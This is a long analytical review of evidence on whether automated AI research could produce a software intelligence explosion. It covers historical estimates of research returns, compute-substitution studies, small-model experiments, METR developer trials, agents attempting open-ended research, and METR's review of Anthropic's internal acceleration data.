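| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' figure for AI companies | 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli's figure for AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1.1 | not reported here |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
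| Learning games from less practice data | 1.6 | not reported here |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not reported here |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The fields are also quite different from frontier AI, since testing an idea for a 1990s chess program did not require a data centre.

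Forethought raised the figures for two reasons. It thought r might double because improvements made after training multiply the gains from better training, and might double again because of new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought then halved to between 0.5 and 2 because compute would no longer be growing. The direction of each adjustment is reasonable, but the sizes are judgements, and together they change the estimate by more than the gap between it and 1.

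Data on research spending suggest a larger cut to r when compute is fixed. If a company spends sensibly, the last dollar spent on each input brings the same gain, and each input's share of the budget equals its weight in research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, a figure Tadepalli uses as a check. Labour therefore has a weight of one-third, and with compute fixed, an r of 1.89 becomes 0.63. Even the top of the range for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07. This assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 1) and that experiments don't need less compute as algorithms improve.

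### How large and fast the burst might be

A fading loop could still bring a large burst of progress, so Forethought also tried to estimate its size. For Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That multiplies research labour by 900 while compute stays constant. The simulation draws random values for three quantities:

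- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after an allowance for scarce compute.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 OOMs before it reaches its limits, and r falls as it gets closer to them.

About 60% of the simulations compressed three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% compressed ten or more. These are years of overall progress at the recent rate, half of which Forethought attributes to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains. Forethought concluded that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast. It did not expect 30 times without a radically new way of building AI, because that would take about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

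The result for 3 times depends little on r. If software progress became 8 times as fast and stayed there, a year would bring eight years' worth of software gains, or four years of overall progress. So the most important input is the initial speed-up, which Forethought based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. On average, they guessed that overall progress would become 5 times as fast (the geometric mean of answers from 2 to 20). When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average rose to 14.

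### Whether labour can replace compute

The weight given to compute matters less if companies can easily substitute labour for compute. Epoch AI said in a post that Forethought quotes that it knew of no good estimate of this elasticity of substitution for AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt. They gathered figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and a company that can easily swap one for the other should have moved heavily towards compute. They therefore estimated

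ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. If the relative price of labour doubles and companies respond by exactly doubling compute per employee, σ is 1. A larger response means that labour and compute are substitutes, and a smaller one means that they are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back.

This version gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, scarce compute would not prevent a software intelligence explosion, but an explosion would still require r to be above 1.

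Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that experiments must be nearly as large as the best models to be useful. Progress would then depend on how many such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a training run. When they added training compute to the equation, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does not speed up progress, however good the researchers are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, so quickly that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

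The two versions still gave opposed answers when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data or left out 2024. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above 1 and 0.89 is below it, so even the version that favours an explosion depends on how compute prices are calculated. In practice 0.89 would not be much of a bottleneck, because with equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could still make progress about 300 times as fast.

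The data are weakest on research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but it probably didn't. The assumption also weakens the version with large experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments in advance. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and prices are left to explain only how many people each company employed.

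I don't think this study should change anyone's view much in either direction, but it does show that the disagreement about compute is mostly about whether small experiments are good enough.

Rougher evidence also suggests that a lack of compute can hold back research. The AI researcher James Bradbury objected to Aschenbrenner that universities have far more machine-learning researchers than the leading companies do, yet contribute little to progress at the frontier, presumably because they have so little compute. Millions of automated researchers might also achieve little if they were short of compute.

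Aschenbrenner replied that until recently most academics were not working on large language models. The rest did not know the companies' secret methods, so they often compared a new idea with a badly tuned model, and nobody could tell whether the idea was an improvement. He argued that automated researchers would know these methods, think much faster than people and have read every paper in the field. He also mentioned a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but was not obviously making faster algorithmic progress.

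The point about secrets is the best of these, because it explains why academics would achieve little even with plentiful compute. The DeepMind comparison is weak because it relies on a rumour about two companies that differ in many other ways. Academics don't provide a clean test for Bradbury either, because they lack compute, secrets and often a reason to care about frontier models.

### Efficiency and automation together

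In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over more research tasks. Each requirement has its own ratio, and both ratios must be above 1.

Tadepalli averaged four estimates of efficiency growth. Half the weight went to an estimate that the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. The other half was split among estimates for language-model training, image recognition, and the part of past progress that helped equally at every scale. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07.

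The average is much higher than the figure for gains that did not depend on scale, which amounted to only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. If only these gains continued on a fixed stock of chips, the ratio would be about 0.1 and there could be no intelligence explosion. That is probably too pessimistic, because a company with a lot of compute could keep finding methods that work at the scale it already has.

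Measuring automation was harder, since nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli used METR's 50% time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and then estimated how human working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Among the longest tasks in METR's suite, the number of tasks falls in a regular pattern as length increases. If research work follows the same pattern, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The automation ratio is 3.45 when only the 46% of the trend that comes from better software is counted.

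The pattern comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fitted the pattern to all the tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automated only about 30% of the remaining work. METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most research.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges. The automation ratio was above 1 in 85% of them and the efficiency ratio in 56%. Both were above 1 in 49%, and these simulations produced an explosion. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency growth was also the main source of uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing its rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared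 with 24% for all the other inputs together.

The central estimate is so close to the threshold that, in the model, an efficiency ratio about 6% lower would rule out an explosion. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute. Counting it as a research input makes total input grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which lowers the ratio from 1.07 to 0.8.

### The sceptical estimates of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current strength of the loop, while people still do much of the research. They took r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips had each roughly tripled every year. By their figures, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To sustain the loop, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, so each ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive (1% / 0.065).

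Using companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers, they calculated that each point had added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of the 15% the loop needed. Compounded over the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 9% a point would make research 5.6 times as productive, and 15% would make it 16 times as productive.

In their model, the gain from an extra point also equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how far a better model can stand in for more copies. For the gain to reach 15%, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI if that number is 0.3, and slightly more than all of it if the number is 0.15. No company publishes that share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI said in July that the portion of its research compute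 used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

However, this conclusion depends on the assumption that efficiency triples every year. If it grows sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, r is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to 9.4%, almost exactly what the companies' reports imply. If it grows tenfold, as Epoch AI guesses, the threshold is 7.3% and the loop already sustains itself. Changing only the efficiency growth rate is a little misleading, because some of the studies that find faster growth do so by concluding that compute adds less capability, which would raise the threshold again. Engineers' reports also probably overstate the gain to research as a whole, since writing code is only part of it.

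In a July note on the work, published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but did not find the evidence for any overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more confident. In a September guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he wrote that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used above, where 1 is self-sustaining, that puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6. He argues that AI research has diminishing returns at every step, so full automation would not be enough without a conceptual breakthrough. He also thinks benchmarks make AI look far better at research than it is, and cites OpenAI's data on how often its models need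 human help. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he says he could be wrong, as earlier forecasters were when they underestimated AI.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam extended the argument to many agents working in parallel. He found that adding agents speeds up work on a list of separate problems, but that the gains on a single hard problem shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from adding agents.

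Naam's evidence lowers r only if copies of an AI duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, because estimates of r from past data already include the waste from human duplication. Copies might duplicate more, since copies of one model tend to think alike. But a company can also use its chips to run fewer copies at higher speed, which avoids some of the duplication. And many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and extremely hard question about the equations of fluid flow.

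The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by looking at spending, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They agree that AI progress has accelerated, but show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

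Both sides should expect each doubling of efficiency to take more research than the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more, and progress still accelerates. So the finding that ideas are getting harder to find rules out very little without an estimate of how much harder.

Other replies to the sceptics use different evidence. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, guessed that AI caused about 80% of the company's current acceleration. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. Neither reply gives a value for r, but a sustained acceleration caused mostly by AI would be hard to reconcile with a feedback loop as weak as the one Naam describes.

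### What a slowdown in compute would do

The same data can show what happens if compute growth slows while people still do the research. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied this in 2025, treating the growth of METR's time horizons as proportional to the growth of effective compute. Tadepalli used their estimate that software accounts for 46% of this growth, which leaves 54% for larger training runs. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the time horizon would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. Given the uncertainty in the software share, the doubling time could be anywhere from 185 to 420 days.

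But algorithms might not keep improving at the same rate without more compute for experiments, which is a version of Bradbury's objection. In that case, halving the growth of compute could eventually halve the growth of the time horizon.

### Weak measures of inputs and outputs

Most of the disagreement about r comes from the numbers used to calculate it. Staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth, r is about 1.07 using company staff and about 4.4 using sector-wide staff. Companies do use outside work. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and came from computer vision. The true r is closer to 4.4 if outsiders contribute a great deal, and closer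 to 1.07 if Bradbury is right that they contribute little, so his objection counts against an explosion in two ways.

Headcount is also a flawed measure of research input, because company totals usually include sales and operations staff and count a new graduate the same as a leading researcher. Counts of published papers leave out most of the research done inside companies. Total spending would avoid some of these problems, but nobody has a suitable price index for AI research, where the cost of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

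The output figures are no better. Estimates of efficiency growth disagree widely, and most describe training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model. Prices reflect that cost only roughly. The price of a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but cheaper chips and changes in pricing account for some of the drop. The input and output figures also cover different periods. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth starts in late 2022, and the main one for efficiency covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

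The division also assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate. If progress was accelerating, the ratio understates r when the cause was a recent jump in research effort, and overstates it when the cause was AI already doing some of the research, because a count of human staff misses that work. Both probably happened after 2024, and growth rates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

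Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty in these estimates by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI to do research.

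## Experiments on how AI research gets done and whether AI can do it

Experiments let researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with historical data. The experiments so far test two assumptions behind the forecast, that algorithms can keep improving without more compute and that AI can do the work of improving them.

### Rebuilding past progress with small models

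The 2024 study of language models implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period.

The experiments started with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It had only 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each experiment replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same pretraining loss. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range helped most, making training 87% more efficient. A modern rule for adjusting the parameters made it 67% more efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order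 made it 44% more efficient. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training improved efficiency by less than 5%.

These gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes gives a 3.55-fold improvement in training efficiency, but together the four improved it only 1.33-fold. An LSTM, the usual network for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer with every tested change included. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one further design change bring the total gain to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times short of 22,000.

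Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They assumed a minimum loss of 1.9. The loss above that minimum fell as a power of training compute C, with an exponent of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.28 (because 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28), so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

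The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target for the loss and 29-fold at a harder one. It extrapolates to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two factors, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in orders of magnitude.

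This is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI noted that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale that matters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A cruder version of the same test gave a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain each time, so the finding that scale matters is much more secure than the estimate of the total.

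### What scale-dependence means for a fixed stock of chips

A company gets most of the benefit of a scale-dependent innovation by training larger and larger models with it. The resulting gains can look like a steady flow of new ideas even when there are none. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. As training runs grow, the efficiency of these models rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary Transformer.

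With a fixed stock of chips, that kind of growth would mostly stop. Gains that did not depend on scale totaled a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, the figure that reduced Tadepalli's efficiency ratio to about 0.1. Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The estimated advantage is 7-fold for a run of 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

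But the same experiments also give the other side some support. At 2017 compute levels, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer improved efficiency about 77-fold. If automated researchers found another change that good, a company could gain nearly two orders of magnitude without adding chips. However, human researchers found only one such change in the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

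Forethought thinks that scale-dependence can raise or lower the chance of a software intelligence explosion. It means that less of the past progress would have happened at constant compute, so a forecaster who expects the future to resemble the past should expect less progress. But it also makes the past a worse guide, because there could be many more algorithms worth finding at today's scale than at earlier ones. If an explosion began after companies had scaled up further, there might be more left to find than if it began now.

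None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, because a model that rarely solves practice problems leaves almost nothing to reward in training. No published experiment has measured this dependence.

### Testing ideas on small models

Scale-dependence also affects how researchers find ideas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted well-known innovations by whether their benefit depended on compute and tried them on a small model. The compute-dependent ones did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might have rejected some of the best ideas in the field.

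Small experiments have misled people before. In 2020, a paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of training text. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. By then, companies had trained several large language models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to technical choices that matter most in small models.

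Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers can fix this by tuning small models properly. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. They could not see a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. A law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

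They then used the method to find where in each layer the normalisation step should go, a question that had taken the field years to settle, and got the now-standard answer. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs would occupy that GPU for less than eleven days. AI agents are well suited to tedious searches like this. If the method works, compute for experiments would be less of a bottleneck than it seems from past practice.

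Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, and they expect research on training data to need different techniques. Their largest model is also much smaller than commercial models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes several new training methods whose advantage over a plain Transformer grows with compute, but reports that a constant advantage is more common.

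Their finding about tuning also raises a doubt about the LSTM result. Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, trying eight values at each size. Their slope for the Transformer matches other published work, but they found very little published on how LSTMs scale. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might have improved the LSTM, which would make the gain from the Transformer smaller.

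### Better data or better algorithms

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2026, measured the effects of algorithms and data separately. The experimenters took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

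Multiplying the two gains would give about 44. When the experimenters measured both changes together, efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. The usual estimate is threefold a year, which would compound to 729-fold over the same period. Their reasons for the gap include the small scale, the simple benchmarks and the choice of one recipe for each year.

They also doubt that the result holds for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so every bad page in its training data does harm, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Much research on model design also went into keeping very large training runs stable, which a small run does not need. Their result is fairly good evidence that data mattered a great deal, but weak evidence about how much of the progress at the frontier came from data.

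If data is the main driver, automating the research might be easier. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data were the kind that automated researchers could simply test, by training on different mixtures and comparing the results. However, the supply of good text is finite, and most of the collections in the experiment were different selections from the same web archive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

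### Trials with software developers

METR (2026) describes two trials of whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The first trial, in early 2025, had 16 developers. The second began in August 2025 with 57, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
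|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR writes the last result as a "speedup" of −4%, meaning that tasks took 4% less time, though it is easy to misread as a slowdown. The 18% reduction in task time for returning developers corresponds to working about 1.2 times as fast, and the favourable end of the interval corresponds to 1.6 times as fast. Neither result in the second trial is clearly different from no effect.

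The first trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-ups, since METR found that developers' reports could be quite unreliable.

METR does not trust the second trial either. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

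These effects removed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate, though METR could not say by how much. It also had trouble measuring time spent, because developers who set an agent to work on one task often did something else while they waited.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how quickly people finish chosen tasks, but AI research also involves deciding which tasks are worth doing. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) uses METR's first trial as an example of why an agent's ability in a laboratory test may not carry over to people's work.

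### Giving agents a researcher's question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a team led by Peter Kirgis and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton tested whether agents could do a whole research project. The team used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data or on the web. An agent got each paper's main question, and the original authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for a conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

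One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, further GPU credits and six days, including a one-day extension.

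The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They thought the literature reviews were impressive and the first ideas sensible, much like their own early ones. The agents also did all of the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU set-ups. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, because 9 of the 11 who had made a prediction about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

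The agents failed mainly in judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which one author called "a huge leap". The AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the same faults as the human authors, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

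Abandoning an idea after one weak result on a small test would be especially harmful when the idea helps only at scale. An agent that did this would probably have abandoned many such innovations.

A second run of the tables question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, ended with much the same faults. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its budget too quickly, using up all $3,000 in just over two days.

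The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. There was no human comparison, and a person given the same question and six days might also have written a bad paper. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that this could have affected the design or their reading of the logs. They report in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they spent over a hundred hours on the logs. They also published the reviews so that others could check them.

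The result applies to agents from mid-2026, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. They planned further trials with newer models.

Newer agents have made some progress on related tasks. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, a less selective venue than a conference's main programme, and gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10. Another model, Muse Wonder, gave them an average of 4.1 and rated none good enough for the main programme. Both scored the papers higher on correctness than on novelty. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the human authors scored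 their two papers higher on originality than on quality, and thought that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. AI reviewers may also be too lenient, since the agents' internal reviewer in the shadow evaluations mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the human experts rejected outright.

Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Before the shadow evaluations, they had beaten expert humans at optimising the training of a GPT-2-level model. In November, EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the machine-learning benchmark FrontierML when they had more compute and data. Opus 4.8 had left much of its budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at a leading company is open-ended and how much consists of improving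 a score. If most of that work is like Greenblatt's example of testing data mixtures, agents could automate a large part of it without being able to write a good paper.

### Experiments that could settle more

Two of the researchers who estimated r from historical data have proposed a more direct test, which would randomly give research teams different amounts of compute and compare how much they improve their algorithms. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, as company budgets suggest, a team with ten times the chips should make up to about 4.6 times as much progress (10^(2/3)). If clever researchers can get by with small experiments, the difference should be much smaller. The experiment would not rely on the prices and guessed compute figures that weakened Whitfill and Wu's study.

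A test that gave every team the same chips but different numbers of agents would imitate a software intelligence explosion more closely. In either version, somebody would have to try each team's improvements at large scale, because teams with few chips might otherwise win with tricks that work only on small models. Those large-scale trials could cost as much as training a leading model.

The same researchers suggest isolating the role of data and checking how well improvements found in small runs transfer to large ones. The experiments by Lourie and colleagues and the one Patel published do some of this, but at very small scale. Patel's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶.

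METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, and trials in which every developer works on the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Kirgis and colleagues have invited people who disagree with them to help design future evaluations.

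Testing one agent on one question is reasonable for finding out what agents get wrong, but it is a poor way to predict what thousands of them would achieve. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of producing a good paper. Two attempts would both fail about 90% of the time, so two rejections do little to distinguish a 5% chance from zero. Yet 10,000 attempts would yield about 500 good papers. At $3,000 per attempt, the model credits would cost $30 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

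The company would also need a way to pick out the 500. The AI reviewers rejected every draft from the main runs apart from some early ones that one lenient reviewer liked. They were right to reject bad papers, but the runs didn't show whether they would recognise a good one. A company could also use a reliable reviewer's verdicts to train agents by reinforcement learning.

The attempts might not be independent either. Two different models made most of the same mistakes on the tables question, and 10,000 copies of one model could all abandon the same good idea on the first day. The copies would also compete for chips. The agents in the shadow evaluations had more compute than they used, so those trials could not show the effects of a shortage.

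Trials are also slow. METR began its second trial in August 2025, and when it published the results six months later, it already believed that AI was helping developers more than in early 2025. A trial of compute budgets would probably take at least as long, because teams need time to find and test improvements. It would have to take place inside a leading AI company, whose managers would have to withhold chips from some of their own teams while competitors kept going.

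## Measurements from inside the AI companies

Nobody has yet published a trial of that kind. The closest thing is an outside review of one company's records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much AI contributed. METR published its findings on 5 November. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

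METR saw most of the information it asked for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on running AI agents. These records include several figures that Cunningham and colleagues had asked companies to publish. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

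METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and the team still disagreed internally. The conclusion deserves a little more weight because it went against METR's expectations.

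### How METR arrived at a doubling

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes how Anthropic checks whether the index's rate of growth has changed. The company fits one straight line to the scores before a break and another to the scores after it, then compares their slopes. If the index rose 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the ratio of the slopes would be 1.9.

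That is METR's estimate for Anthropic's models since October 2025, or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

The estimate is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. When METR varied its analysis choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models instead of only Anthropic's. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. METR also lists reasons to think that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make its later growth look faster by comparison.

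The comparison may also be unfair to other developers, because METR did not have the access to their unreleased models that it had to Anthropic's. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, The Indian Express reported. The system card for Haiku 5.5 (the document on a model's tests that a company publishes with it) had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

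Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, about when METR's baseline period starts, so the baseline was already fast. Multiplying the two accelerations would put Anthropic's recent pace at about 3.6 times the industry's pace before 2024. This figure is only suggestive, because Epoch's index tracks the best public model from any company, while the other tracks Anthropic's own models.

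### How much METR attributes to AI

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit, and the company would make 1.2 units without it. In this example, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2).

METR stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain. It also thought AI's share had grown over time and that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

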